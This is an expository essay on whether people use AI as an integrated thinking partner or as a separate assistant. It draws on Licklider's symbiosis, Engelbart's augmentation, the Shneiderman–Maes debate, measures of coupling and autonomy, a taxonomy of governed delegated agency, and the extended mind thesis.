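# AI as an Integrated Partner or a Separate Assistant: Symbiotic and Tool-like Relations between Humans and AI

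## Where the distinction comes from

People can work with an artificial intelligence (AI) system as an integrated partner or as a separate assistant. An integrated partner takes part in a person's thinking while it is under way, and afterwards the two contributions are hard to tell apart. A separate assistant receives a request, works away from the person and returns a result for the person to judge. Researchers had begun to describe this contrast, under other names, by the early 1960s, when a user might wait days for a computer's printout.

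Suppose a school governor has to write to parents who want to keep their village school open, making the case for closing it. She uses a text editor that suggests how to finish each sentence as she types. She takes half of one suggestion and rejects the next. A third mentions bus journeys, which she had not considered, so she rewrites her second paragraph around them. After an hour she has an argument, but she can't say with confidence which parts of it began with her. On another day she types four lines of instructions and gets back a finished draft of nine hundred words. She marks two claims as weak and asks for another version. This draft may be as good as the one she wrote with the editor, but she does most of her own reasoning about it after the text is complete, and she knows exactly which words are hers.

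The same program, a language model, could have done both jobs. A language model computes, from the text so far, how probable each possible next word or word fragment is. Developers train it by adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions on an enormous body of writing. To produce text, the program picks a likely fragment, adds it to the end and repeats. A model with only this training is called a base model. It continues whatever text a user gives it, so it may follow a question with an answer or with five more questions in the same style. The chat assistants most people know have been trained further to follow instructions and reply in turn.

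An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, today usually with a language model at its core. It can search the web, run code or edit files, and the model uses the result of each step to choose the next. A delegated agent works for a long time with little contact with the person who set its goal, which makes it the most separate form of assistance. A brain-computer interface is a device that connects the brain to a computer by reading brain signals and sometimes by stimulating the brain. The best-known early plan for an integrated partner called only for a desk with a display, though a brain-computer interface may seem the more natural hardware.

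### Symbiosis, 1960

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) borrowed the term "symbiosis" from biology, where it means two unlike organisms living closely together. The fig tree, for example, can reproduce only if one species of wasp pollinates it, and the wasp's larva lives in the tree's ovary and depends on it for food. Licklider hoped that human brains and computers would be coupled very tightly "in not too many years", but wrote that no human-computer symbiosis yet existed.

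Licklider distinguished symbiosis from older machines that extended first the human arm and then the eye, which he described with J. D. North's phrase "mechanically extended man". The operator supplied the initiative, the direction and the criterion of success, so the system contained only one organism. Automation had since reversed the roles in some large information and control systems, where the remaining people mainly did jobs that engineers had found infeasible to automate and were there more to help than to be helped. Licklider called these systems "semi-automatic" and said they were not symbiotic either. He also distinguished symbiosis from machines that think alone. He expected those machines to outdo the brain at most things eventually, so he presented the partnership as an interim stage, though perhaps a long one.

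The computers of 1960 solved problems that somebody had already formulated, and they stopped if a case arose that the programmer had not foreseen. Licklider wanted the machine to be useful earlier, while a person is still looking for the right question and could learn by trial and error with a computer that exposed flaws in their reasoning. He also wanted it to be fast enough for urgent decisions. His example was a commander who formulates a problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and next week receives twenty feet of paper covered in numbers. The calculation takes only 47 seconds, but the battle is over by the time he gets the results. This computer is a clear example of a separate assistant, because the commander submits a request and receives a result with no contact in between.

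Licklider had little evidence that thinkers needed closer help, as he admitted. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he himself did during working hours. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, calculating, plotting graphs or telling an assistant how to plot them. At one point he had to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against background noise, each of which used a different measure of speech-to-noise ratio. He spent several hours putting the data into comparable form and then saw what he needed in a few seconds. He was also somewhat embarrassed to notice that he often chose what to attempt by whether the clerical work was feasible. One man's informal log cannot establish how scientists in general spend their time, and Licklider hoped he was untypical but feared he was not. The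 log does explain why he proposed giving the preparation to the machine.

Under that proposal, people set the goals, form the hypotheses, ask the questions, define the criteria and evaluate the computer's output. They also handle very improbable events and step in when the computer has no suitable routine. The computer turns hypotheses into testable models and runs them against data. It simulates mechanisms, transforms figures, and plots a graph in several ways if the person is unsure which they want. It may make elementary evaluations of a course of action when there is enough basis for formal statistical analysis. It may also do some diagnosis and pattern-matching, though Licklider gave it "a clearly secondary status" there. People fill gaps in both a symbiosis and a semi-automatic system, but in a symbiosis they also direct the work.

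He qualified this scheme in two ways. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", which leaves the later years open. And in many operations the human and computer contributions would blend so completely that an analyst could hardly separate them. This would happen, for instance, if both came up with relevant precedents and the computer then suggested the action that the person's intuition already favoured.

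Licklider proposed a modest physical link between person and computer, a desk-surface display on which both would draw graphs and write notes and equations. He complained that most computers offered nothing better than an electric typewriter, and he knew of nothing as convenient as a pencil and doodle pad. On his display, a person would print a symbol by hand and the computer would immediately show the matching character in clean type. The person could also sketch a rough table for the computer to tidy. Licklider compared this to working with another engineer who drew precisely and calculated very quickly. The arrangement relies entirely on sight and hand movements, so using a system through a screen does not make it a mere tool. He also considered speech, and thought that a truly symbiotic exchange would need a vocabulary of about 2,000 words, which nobody could yet make a machine recognise.

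Licklider also observed in the paper that people delegate to computers by specifying steps, but to each other by specifying a goal and leaving the method open. He saw two ways to narrow this gap. Programs might come to devise their own procedures for reaching a stated goal, which is roughly what AI agents now do. Or a person might call up ready-made routines by name and combine them as they worked. He judged the second simpler and likely to arrive sooner, and he regretted that researchers had neglected it.

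### Augmentation, 1962

Two years later, the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962) set out a research programme with a similar aim in *Augmenting Human Intellect*. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'*, the report came from a two-year study at the Stanford Research Institute and guided his work for the rest of his career. By augmenting the intellect, he meant improving a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find a solution.

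Engelbart began with an imaginary architect working at a screen about three feet on a side. The architect enters a reference line, and an excavation appears in the hillside. He specifies a floor slab and concrete walls, adjusts the structure after looking it over, and later moves the whole thing about five feet. The computer, which Engelbart called the "clerk", calculates that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Throughout, the architect keeps lists of specifications and considerations, which he recalls and changes. These grow into a linked structure that Engelbart described as the maturing thought behind the design. Although the clerk has a servant's title and acts on orders, the architect uses what the screen shows him to think through the design, rather than handing off the job and waiting for the result.

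Engelbart wanted to improve what he called the H-LAM/T system, a human using the language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained, rather than just the computer. He held that any amplified intelligence belongs to this whole system and that a change in one part would affect the rest. To make that plausible, he and his colleagues fastened a pencil to a brick and wrote with it. They wrote more slowly and less precisely, their writing got larger when they hurried, and their hands and arms soon tired. Engelbart reasoned that if this had been the only way to write, people would have kept different records, attempted fewer long calculations and carefully reasoned arguments, and ended up with different concepts. The experiment shows only that a bad instrument slows a writer down. The claim that it would change how a whole culture thinks is speculation, and Engelbart said only that the experiment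 gave it intuitive support.

In a fictional section of the report, a trained user named Joe demonstrates a future system to a visitor. Joe sets out an argument as a network of statements, each depending on certain others, because he finds that on paper he has to put them in a single sequence. He also briefly mentions that the computer can statistically predict what a user will type next. A skilled user could "steer through the extrapolated prediction field" and save time and energy. This is close to the governor's sentence-finishing editor. Engelbart presented prediction as an aid to typing, and Joe doesn't discuss predictions that change what the writer meant to say.

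### Direct manipulation and software agents, 1997

By the 1990s, screens and pointing devices were common, and researchers disagreed about how much a program should do without being asked. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated the question at two conferences in January and March 1997. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates.

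Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, his 1982 term for interfaces in which users point at objects on the screen, act on them in small reversible steps and see each effect within a tenth of a second. One of his displays showed 1,500 films as dots, arranged by year and popularity, which users could filter with sliders. Another plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by how many days officials took to settle a treatment plan. The rules allowed 25 days, and users could see at a glance that many cases took much longer. The plot also had odd lines of dots, which Shneiderman's group first took for a bug but which turned out to be drug arrests made in one county on one day. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything a person could see so quickly.

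Responsibility mattered to him even more. He held that users who understand the display and can predict what their actions will do can answer for the results, and he objected to press stories that treated the computer as the responsible party. ACM (1997), the computing society behind the March conference, summarized his side's case when it announced the debate, saying that most people want control and a sense of accomplishment. Maes doubted that they want it all the time. She said that people choosing a film sometimes prefer to be couch potatoes and wait for a suggestion.

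She defined a software agent as a program that knows its user's habits and interests, takes the initiative, keeps running while the user does other things, and adapts as those interests change. One of her group's agents, Kasbah, sold second-hand goods. A student could tell it to ask $12 for a music CD, go no lower than $9 and take up to two months, and the agent would haggle for the student. Another, Letizia, tracked a person's web browsing and searched ahead through the links on the current page for anything likely to interest them.

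Maes argued mainly that overloaded people have to delegate. The web was too large and disorderly for anyone to display whole, and its new users had little training. She would not repair her own car even if the engine had a perfect interface. She partly agreed with critics who said that agents make their users dumb, since a person who never repairs a car never learns about cars, but she preferred to learn about other things. She also accepted some loss of control over details, provided that users could take control back when they wanted and could understand what the agent was doing. Her claims covered cases where mistakes did little harm, such as a poor suggestion of a web page. She thought it would be very hard to make agents that always did the right thing.

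By the end of their debate, Shneiderman and Maes were closer than its billing suggested. Maes called agents and direct manipulation complementary, and imagined adding an agent to Shneiderman's film display to highlight promising regions. Shneiderman accepted adaptive algorithms "below the table" as long as the part the user sees stays predictable. Some of their disagreement arose because he worked mostly with professionals and well-ordered data, while she worked mostly with casual users of the web.

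Neither camp was simply defending an integrated partner. In the film display, the person and the program affect each other many times a minute, but the program suggests no ideas. Kasbah is a delegated agent that doesn't influence its owner's thinking after it receives instructions. Letizia is closer to a partner than either because it makes suggestions while the person is still deciding where to go next.

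### Was one founder for partners and the other for tools?

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a preprint reviewing sixty years of writing on human-AI collaboration, traces the present argument over AI "teammates" and AI "tools" to a split between Licklider and Engelbart. Tong associates Licklider with a co-equal partnership in which each side influences the other, and Engelbart with a system of tools under human control. Tong places Shneiderman's later work in Engelbart's line. In that work, Shneiderman rejects the language of teammates in favour of "supertools", which are meant to combine high automation with high human control.

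Tong's word "co-equal" is hard to reconcile with Licklider's 1960 paper, in which people set the goals and judge the results while the computer does the routine work in between. Tong reports this division of labour himself, shortly after using the word. His best evidence is Licklider's remark about thinking with a computer as one thinks with a colleague whose competence supplements one's own. But that remark ends the story of the commander and the twenty feet of paper, where Licklider's point is how tightly people and computers must be coupled, and it doesn't give the computer a say in the goals. Tong has better support for saying that Licklider wanted more than a tool in the old sense, since Licklider himself contrasted symbiosis with the mere extension of a human operator.

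The other half of the split is doubtful too. Engelbart credited Licklider with the clearest general case for using the modern computer in real-time working association with a person, and he listed his own report among the writings on that subject. Tong also treats mutual adaptation as Licklider's legacy, but it was Engelbart who wrote at length about how a person's language, methods and habits of thought would change along with the machine. The closest Licklider came was to predict that the operator would quickly learn to print legibly enough for the computer to read.

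The contrast between teammate and tool combines two separate questions: how closely a person and a machine work together, and which of them decides the direction of the work. Licklider's computer and Engelbart's clerk are both involved in nearly every step of the person's thinking, but in both designs the person decides the direction.

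## How an integrated partner differs from a separate assistant

The same program can serve as an integrated partner or a separate assistant, so the classification applies to a particular use of it. Six features help to classify a use, and an observer can check each one separately: how often and how fast the two sides interact, who starts an exchange, who directs the work, whether anyone can tell the contributions apart afterwards, whether each side adapts to the other, and what the person can still do if the system is taken away.

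### The six features

The school governor and her sentence-finishing editor affect each other every few seconds. When she orders a finished draft, the exchanges are minutes apart, and Licklider's commander waited a week. A researcher can measure these intervals from a log, but a logged message does not always come from a person. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) kept a coding agent (an AI agent that writes and runs software) going for tens of hours. Whenever the agent stopped and waited for a user, the researchers' program replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." A count of messages would make this look like a long conversation, though no person was replying.

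A separate assistant usually waits for a request, while a partner may offer something unasked. It can do this without having much autonomy. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a chain of agents inside a text editor that pick out the claims in a writer's latest changes and comment on them unprompted. Their task is narrow, and they leave the writing to the writer. A system that starts exchanges also needs a way to hold back. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) compares public descriptions of five widely used coding agents and finds none that documents a meaningful penalty for interrupting the user or an explicit option to stay silent.

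Steering means choosing the direction of the work rather than carrying it out. The person steers in Licklider's symbiosis, but also when typing an order to a chatbot, so steering alone does not separate the two relations. It is also hard to observe. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding-agent sessions, found that users pushed back after roughly 46 per cent of prompts, even in sessions where the agent wrote all the code. Those users were not passive, but a user who writes "that's the wrong file" has only corrected a detail. Someone would have to read the messages to find out how many changed the direction of the work.

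An observer could check whether the contributions can still be separated by asking the person where each claim in the finished work came from and comparing the answers with the log. The log records who typed which words, but it is less reliable for tracing ideas. It would show that the governor typed her second paragraph herself, although she wrote it because a suggestion had mentioned bus journeys.

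People and assistants can each adapt to the other. People learn which ways of phrasing a request work and start using them. *Hedwig* (2026) presents a prototype coding agent that adapts to its user. It records a developer's edits, rejections and corrections, and uses them to maintain written policies on how, and how often, to ask for help. The prototype had not yet been tested with developers. Such an agent could adapt to its user for months and remain a separate assistant, because all it learns is how and when to check in.

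Finally, the observer can take the system away halfway through the job. This shows how much the person depends on it, which is easily confused with how closely the two were thinking together. A tourist may be helpless without a translation program that played no part in her thinking. A good writer could finish an essay without the sentence-finishing editor, though it would probably be a different essay.

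Two of these features define an integrated partner: the timing of the exchanges and whether anyone can tell the contributions apart. Initiative, steering, adaptation and dependence can vary in both relations, and they describe what sort of partner or assistant the AI is.

### Coupling and autonomy

Coupling is how often, how fast and how strongly a person and a system affect each other's next step. Autonomy is how much the system does without a person deciding or approving it. Some published scales treat the two as opposites. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks agents by the role left to the user, from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and, at the highest level of autonomy, observer. A collaborator can take over the work at any point, while an observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. Coupling falls as autonomy rises here only because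 the scale defines its levels that way.

The role names also need care, because "consultant" can refer to either the user or the AI. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, sets this kind of ranking beside an earlier one by Morris and colleagues. In the earlier ranking, the AI is the consultant and gives substantial help only when a person calls on it. When the user is the consultant, the agent plans and acts on its own initiative over long periods.

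If coupling and autonomy are treated as separate dimensions, there are four combinations, and each has a plain example.

| | Little autonomy | Much autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **Close coupling** | A code-completion program suggests the next line every few seconds, and the programmer takes it or ignores it | A coding agent plans its own steps, edits files and runs tests while the programmer watches and redirects it every minute or so |
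| **Loose coupling** | A computer of 1960 runs a calculation that somebody else has fully specified and returns a printout next week | A desktop agent compiles a report overnight, and the user reads it in the morning |

The bottom row holds only separate assistants, and the agent that works overnight is a delegated agent. The top row can include integrated partners, but some closely coupled systems, such as Shneiderman's film display, are not integrated partners.

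Usage data suggest that both cells under "much autonomy" are occupied, sometimes by the same product. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds, where a turn runs from when the agent starts work to when it stops. One turn in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September 2025, though that figure later fell somewhat.

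In the same data, experienced users gave the agent more autonomy but also interrupted it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions users did so in over 40 per cent. New users interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns, and experienced users in around 9 per cent. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action beforehand to watching and stepping in. That seems plausible, but every manual approval is also an exchange, so total contact between user and agent may have fallen even as interruptions rose. The figures also compare new users with those who stayed, and they come from the company that sells the product.

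Designers have also argued for the combination. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites Shneiderman's later work to support this, and proposes asking what the coupling should achieve as well as what the machine should do.

### Part of one's own thinking, or someone else

"Partner" has two meanings, and writers on AI shift between them. In everyday speech, a partner is usually a teammate, another party who works on the same job. *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) describes this kind of relation, in which a human and an AI are two cognitive agents in a joint system led by the human. It applies theories of human teams to the pair, and one of its examples is a driver who shares the driving with a car's onboard agent.

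A partner can also be something a person thinks *with*, as some people think with a notebook. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, distinguish AI as a tool, as a social agent and as part of the self, and argue for the last. They consider "thought partner" an advance on "tool", but object that it still describes an interaction between distinct agents.

A person can ask a teammate for a second opinion, hear a disagreement, and report later who held which view, but nobody does this with their own train of thought. The governor's editor is closer to the notebook. It has no name or standpoint, and she would find it odd to say that it disagreed with her. A chatbot with a name, a warm manner and a stated opinion resembles a teammate much more. But a friendly personality is very weak evidence of integration, because such a chatbot is still as separate as a contractor in another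 city if it only returns finished drafts.

"Integrated partner" is used here in the notebook sense, which requires the system to take part in the person's thinking. The term leaves open the further philosophical question of whether the system is literally part of the person's mind.

### Five test cases

An accountant may use a calculator hundreds of times a day and get each answer at once, but it is still a separate assistant because their contributions stay separate. She chooses to multiply 17 by 243, and the calculator supplies 4,131. *Synthetic Resonance* (2026) would even deny that the two are coupled, since it excludes any interaction in which one side's output is wholly a function of what the other side does, with no dynamics of its own. Trying different figures in quick succession might well change the accountant's mind about a budget, but the calculator's output would still depend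 entirely on what she keyed in.

Satellite navigation is harder to classify, but it is a separate assistant, though a closely coupled one, because it and the driver divide the work cleanly. The driver is usually not thinking about the route, so the device does that part of the job for her instead of taking part in her thinking, and she could say exactly which part it does. It resembles a partner in frequency and dependence. It gives an instruction every minute or so and recalculates within seconds of a wrong turn, and a driver who loses it in a strange city may be lost. A driver who compares three suggested routes, remembers the roadworks on one and settles on a fourth is nearer to a partnership.

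Code completion, which suggests the next lines of a program as someone types, is the clearest integrated partner of the five because its suggestions arrive before the programmer has settled how to write the line. A suggestion can change what she writes even when she rejects it, and afterwards she may not remember whether the structure of a function was her idea. A simpler version of the same product, which closes brackets and finishes long names, saves typing, much like the prediction that Engelbart's Joe used, but doesn't contribute to the thinking.

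Whether a chatbot is an integrated partner or a separate assistant depends on whether the exchange takes place before its user has made up her mind. Remembering her job, her projects and how she likes things put helps the chatbot adapt to her, but doesn't make it an integrated partner, just as a tailor doesn't become one by keeping her measurements. If she asks for a finished letter, the chatbot is a separate assistant, however well informed it is. If she spends an evening working out with it whether to leave her job, trying one reason after another, it is an integrated partner, even with its memory switched off.

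The desktop agent is a newer type of product, an AI agent that does office work using the folders, applications and websites a user chooses to give it access to. With Anthropic's *Claude Cowork*, a current example, the user states what they need and leaves the method open. The agent splits a large project into parts that run at the same time, and returns a presentation, a spreadsheet or a piece of research for review. It can open web pages, click, type and fill in forms. It keeps working after the user closes the laptop, and according to Anthropic its scheduled tasks run on remote servers even when all the user's devices are offline. Typical jobs include a daily summary of messages and email and a weekly report compiled from spreadsheets. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) also describes standing instructions, such as a preferred tone or background on the user's role, which apply to every session.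 These descriptions come from the product's maker, so they are better evidence of what it is for than of how well it works.

An agent of this type that works unattended for hours is a delegated agent, because the gap between exchanges is long enough that the user does her thinking about the report after it is written. Long runs may also need outside help. In *Is this machine playing?*, the coding agent tended to fall into idle loops after a few hours, until the researchers began restarting its session every hour and letting it keep its notes.

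The same desktop agent shows each step as it works, so a user can follow along and redirect it. A user who does this all afternoon has moved from loose to close coupling with the agent without changing a setting. Anthropic is also combining the agent with its ordinary chat assistant in a single product, so it will become harder to tell from the product's name how closely a user and the AI work together.

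### Autonomous, delegated and symbiotic agency

The taxonomy in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Dias Ferreira, September 2026) sorts agents by authority and brings in contact only at the end. The first step is to decide whether a system is an agent at all. To qualify, it must have lasting aims, perceive its situation, weigh how much that situation matters, choose within limits, and revise what it does based on the results. A thermostat fails because it only compares a temperature with a number. A chatbot without memory comes closer but still fails, because it judges each conversation using only that conversation. Dias Ferreira counts a chatbot that has memory across conversations and can use tools as a minimal agent.

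An agent is *delegated* if it has a mandate in force and *autonomous* if it does not. A mandate is a record of what the agent may do on behalf of someone else, the principal, who created the record and can revoke it. The classification does not depend on who owns the machine or where its goals first came from. A program that masters a game by playing against itself is autonomous. A self-driving car, though usually called autonomous, is delegated because its owner sets the destination and can override the trip.

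*Symbiotic* agency is delegated agency that meets three further conditions. The agent's mandate must continue from one task to the next. The agent must keep track of the principal's situation and maintain an estimate of the principal's condition, such as stress or fatigue, and of that estimate's uncertainty. It must also learn what matters to the principal, within limits the principal has authorized. A coding agent that completes one task for a developer is delegated but not symbiotic, because its mandate ends with the task.

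Dias Ferreira calls the behaviour he wants from such agents "governed". An agent's behaviour is *proactive* if no instruction prompted it and the agent's readiness to act exceeded a threshold. Urgency lowers the threshold, while risk, uncertainty and the disruption an interruption would cause raise it. Proactive behaviour is *governed* if the agent also has permission to do it.

In his example, an assistant hears its principal agree to a colleague's request for a revised report by Friday. Without being instructed, it notes the obligation, sees that Friday is full, books time earlier in the week and drafts an outline. It waits for a natural break in the conversation before mentioning any of this. It isn't permitted to send messages without confirmation, so it leaves the principal to send the report; sending it itself would have been proactive but ungoverned.

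Governance in the wider sense covers the mechanisms that keep this true over time. These include a record of the mandate, traces of what the agent did, and ways to detect a departure, correct it or revoke the authority. Governance also covers learning, so the agent may learn to act better within its limits, but the limits change only with explicit approval. Controls on what the agent may perceive and what it may do are kept separate from anything it learns. Dias Ferreira presents only a design and reports no empirical results.

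He presents symbiotic agency as the governed form of Licklider's vision, but the coupling he requires is different because it need not involve the person's reasoning. An assistant could meet all three conditions by following someone's calendar, messages and heart rate all day and quietly dealing with small matters. Code completion does involve the programmer's reasoning, but it is not symbiotic under these conditions because it has no standing mandate and keeps no estimate of the programmer's state. "Symbiotic" in this taxonomy therefore overlaps with "integrated partner" but does not mean the same thing.

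### Measuring coupling in bits

All the judgements so far rest on somebody looking at a case and deciding. Gutoreva and colleagues suggest instead measuring the mutual information between human and AI decisions over repeated interaction. Mutual information is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin.

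Suppose a loan officer sees a program's suggestion, yes or no, before she decides on each application. The program suggests yes half the time, and she departs from its yeses as often as from its noes. Someone who has not seen the suggestion can only guess at her decision, so the uncertainty is one full bit. If she follows a share *p* of the suggestions, the mutual information is

I = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

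At 90 per cent this gives 1 − 0.137 − 0.332, or about 0.53 bits per decision. At 60 per cent it gives 1 − 0.442 − 0.529, or about 0.03. So when she follows the program one third less often, the measured coupling falls by nearly 95 per cent. The coupling is zero at 50 per cent and returns to 0.53 at 10 per cent, because an officer who nearly always does the opposite of what the program suggests is as predictable as one who nearly always follows its suggestions.

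A high value shows that her decisions and the program's are related, but not why. A trainee who has no idea how to judge an application might accept 90 per cent of the program's suggestions, while a veteran never looks at them. In this example, half the applications deserve approval, and the veteran and the program each judge about 94.7 per cent of all applications correctly, with unrelated mistakes that fall evenly on good and bad applications. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.947² + 0.053² of cases, or about 90 per cent. The trainee and the veteran therefore both score 0.53 bits, even though the program has no influence on the veteran. Her decisions usually match its suggestions because both respond to the same applications.

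Mutual information is also the same in both directions, so it doesn't show whether a chatbot has learned to predict its user's choices or the user has learned to adopt the chatbot's.

Measuring the AI's influence also requires knowing what the same people decide without it. If the trainee and the veteran judge a set of applications with the suggestions hidden, the veteran still agrees with what the program would have suggested on 90 per cent of them, so her figure stays at 0.53 bits. The trainee, who is now guessing, agrees on about half, and his figure drops to zero. Most people would fall somewhere in between. An officer who agrees with the program on 70 per cent of applications unaided and on 90 per cent with its help goes from 0.12 bits to 0.53, and only the rise might be due to the program's influence. People also change their minds for no particular reason, so a careful study would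 have another group decide twice with no suggestions either time.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also requires an uninfluenced baseline and applies it case by case. If the officer first answered yes and the program then advises yes, her final yes doesn't show whether she relied on the program. Only cases where her first answer differs from the advice can show that.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) lists what a researcher would have to record for each decision: the true answer, the person's unaided judgement, the AI's judgement and the final decision. Marking the last three as right or wrong gives eight patterns. In one, the person was right but the AI and the final decision were wrong, which is the pattern expected from harmful deference. In another, the person was wrong but the AI and the final decision were right. The proposed index cannot distinguish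 these patterns because it uses only the AI's judgement and the final decision.

In the same sentence, Gutoreva and colleagues offer an alternative measure, which is how far people's conclusions diverge from AI suggestions "under matched conditions". If this is only a rate of disagreement, it has the same problem, because the trainee and the veteran both disagree with the AI on 10 per cent of applications. If "matched conditions" means the same cases decided without the AI, the measure would supply the baseline.

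Even with a baseline, the method needs a list of the person's decisions and a separate list of the machine's. Loan officers produce such lists, but the governor using the sentence-finishing editor does not, because she takes half of one suggestion and rewrites a paragraph around another. The index is therefore hardest to apply where the partnership is closest. A researcher could still give some governors the editor, have others write without it, and count how many in each group mention the buses.

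## Whether an AI can be part of a person's mind

An AI system may take part in someone's thinking without being part of their mind, just as a friend does when helping them talk through a problem. Some philosophers defend the extended mind thesis, which holds that things outside the body can literally be part of a person's mind. Their standard example is a paper notebook. If a notebook can be part of someone's mind, a chatbot that keeps notes on its user might be too.

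### The argument of 1998

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) is the best-known statement of the thesis that a person's mind can extend beyond the brain. The philosopher Brie Gertler divides its argument into two parts. The first is that thinking may take place partly outside the brain. The second, which she considers more contentious, is that particular beliefs may also lie outside it.

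The case for processes starts from the computer game Tetris, in which a player turns falling shapes to fit the gaps below. Turning a shape in the head takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Turning it on the screen takes about 100, plus 200 to select the button. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio had found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, and not only to place it. Clark and Chalmers then imagined a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. They asked why, if the implant's work is part of the player's thinking, the button's work is not. Their argument uses what philosophers call the parity principle: if we would readily count a process as thinking when it happens in the head, then a part of the world that does the same thing is part of the thinking.

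The case for beliefs compares two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street as well. The argument has five steps:

1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, since people believe many things that they are not thinking about.
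2. Stored information counts as a belief because of its role: it is there when the person needs it, and it guides what she does.
3. Otto's entry has the same role in his life as Inga's memory has in hers.
4. Whether the information is inside or outside the skin makes no difference by itself.
5. Otto therefore believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook.

Clark and Chalmers add a Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street, so they conclude that the two men have different beliefs even though their brains are identical.

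A critic could say that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and learns where the museum is when he reads it. Clark and Chalmers answer that this is "one step too many". It would add a step to the explanation of almost everything Otto does, and nobody explains Inga's actions by her beliefs about her memory. The answer works less well when Otto misplaces the notebook, because his search for it makes sense only if he has beliefs about what is in it. But Clark and Chalmers argued that people ought to use the word "belief" in a way that includes Otto, even if they ordinarily don't, because the wider notion is more useful in explanation.

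They also listed four features that make Otto's case clear. The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant. He can easily get the information in it. He automatically endorses what he reads there. He also consciously endorsed each entry in the past, which is why it is in the notebook. They called this last condition "arguable", since a person might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering.

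### An assistant that keeps notes

Suppose the school governor has used one chatbot for a year, and its software keeps notes between conversations on pupil numbers, the names of parents she has met, and bus times. When she asks a question, the software finds the notes that seem relevant and adds them to the language model's input.

Her notes meet the constant-availability condition if she consults them before every meeting and hardly ever answers a parent without them. If she often says "I don't know" instead of checking them, they count less clearly as her beliefs. Clark and Chalmers expected the internet to fail their conditions except for people who were unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them, though they thought some files on a person's own computer might pass. Someone with a phone who asks a chatbot about everything may well be such an exception. A short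 loss of service need not matter, since Otto can't consult his notebook in the shower and Inga can't consult her memory while asleep. But a failure at one company could cut off many people at once. According to an article in New Scientist, Clark thinks handing mental work to outside things is neither good nor bad in itself, but he worries about how vulnerable people become if online services such as generative AI are unavailable.

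Easy access depends on how well the software searches. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, built a chatbot called Digital Andy that answers questions from Clark's own writings. They cut 58 publications, almost 980,000 words, into pieces and converted each piece into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each question, the software finds the pieces with the closest numbers and passes them to a language model. When the pieces were whole sections, the chatbot couldn't tell that Clark owned a cat, even though the fact was in the store. The search found a passage about the cat, Lolo, when the pieces were single paragraphs. The governor's notes could similarly contain a bus time that the search misses because of how she words her question. Clark and Chalmers accepted that a slow or inefficient memory still holds beliefs, but they were more reluctant to say so of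 one that yields mixed results after a struggle.

She will endorse some notes automatically but not others. She probably accepts the bus times without thinking but checks anything about employment law, so the notes might contain some of her beliefs about buses but none about redundancy pay.

Past endorsement is the hardest condition to meet. She dictated some of the notes, and those are like Otto's entries. The software wrote others. After an evening when she was only trying out the argument for closing the school, it may have noted that she favours closing it. She has never read that note, so she has never endorsed it. A newly generated answer can't meet the condition, because it did not exist until she asked for it. She may come to believe it by reading it, but people come to believe what they read in newspapers in the same way.

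The argument about Tetris does not require past endorsement. A rotation can be part of working out where the shape goes even if the player did not approve it beforehand. Generative AI therefore fits the thesis about processes better than the thesis about beliefs. If the governor had thought of the bus journeys in her own head, people would call that part of her thinking, and the parity principle gives a reason to treat the editor's suggestion the same way.

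### A notebook that writes back

Otto's notebook stores what he has already accepted, but an editor that finishes sentences can change what its user means to say. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) proposes a separate category for such cases, between intention and extension, and uses drawing and writing as examples. The governor did not intend to write about buses until the editor suggested them. That influence may bring the editor closer to her mind than a notebook could be, but it also makes it harder to say that the mind being extended is hers, since part of the aim came from outside.

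Clark and Chalmers thought a person's mind could extend into other people. In an unusually interdependent couple, they wrote, one partner's beliefs might do for the other what the notebook does for Otto, and a waiter at a favourite restaurant might hold a customer's beliefs about his favourite meals. They asked for a high degree of trust, reliance and accessibility. A chatbot's ability to converse therefore does not rule it out as part of a person's mind.

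*AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI-extender" for a device that performs part of its user's thinking and is not autonomous itself, although the person and device together are. One example is a navigation app that a taxi driver always uses and doesn't question unless something seems wrong. The definition excludes AI systems that act on their own, such as delivery robots. By the same reasoning, a desktop agent that compiles a report overnight is not an extender either.

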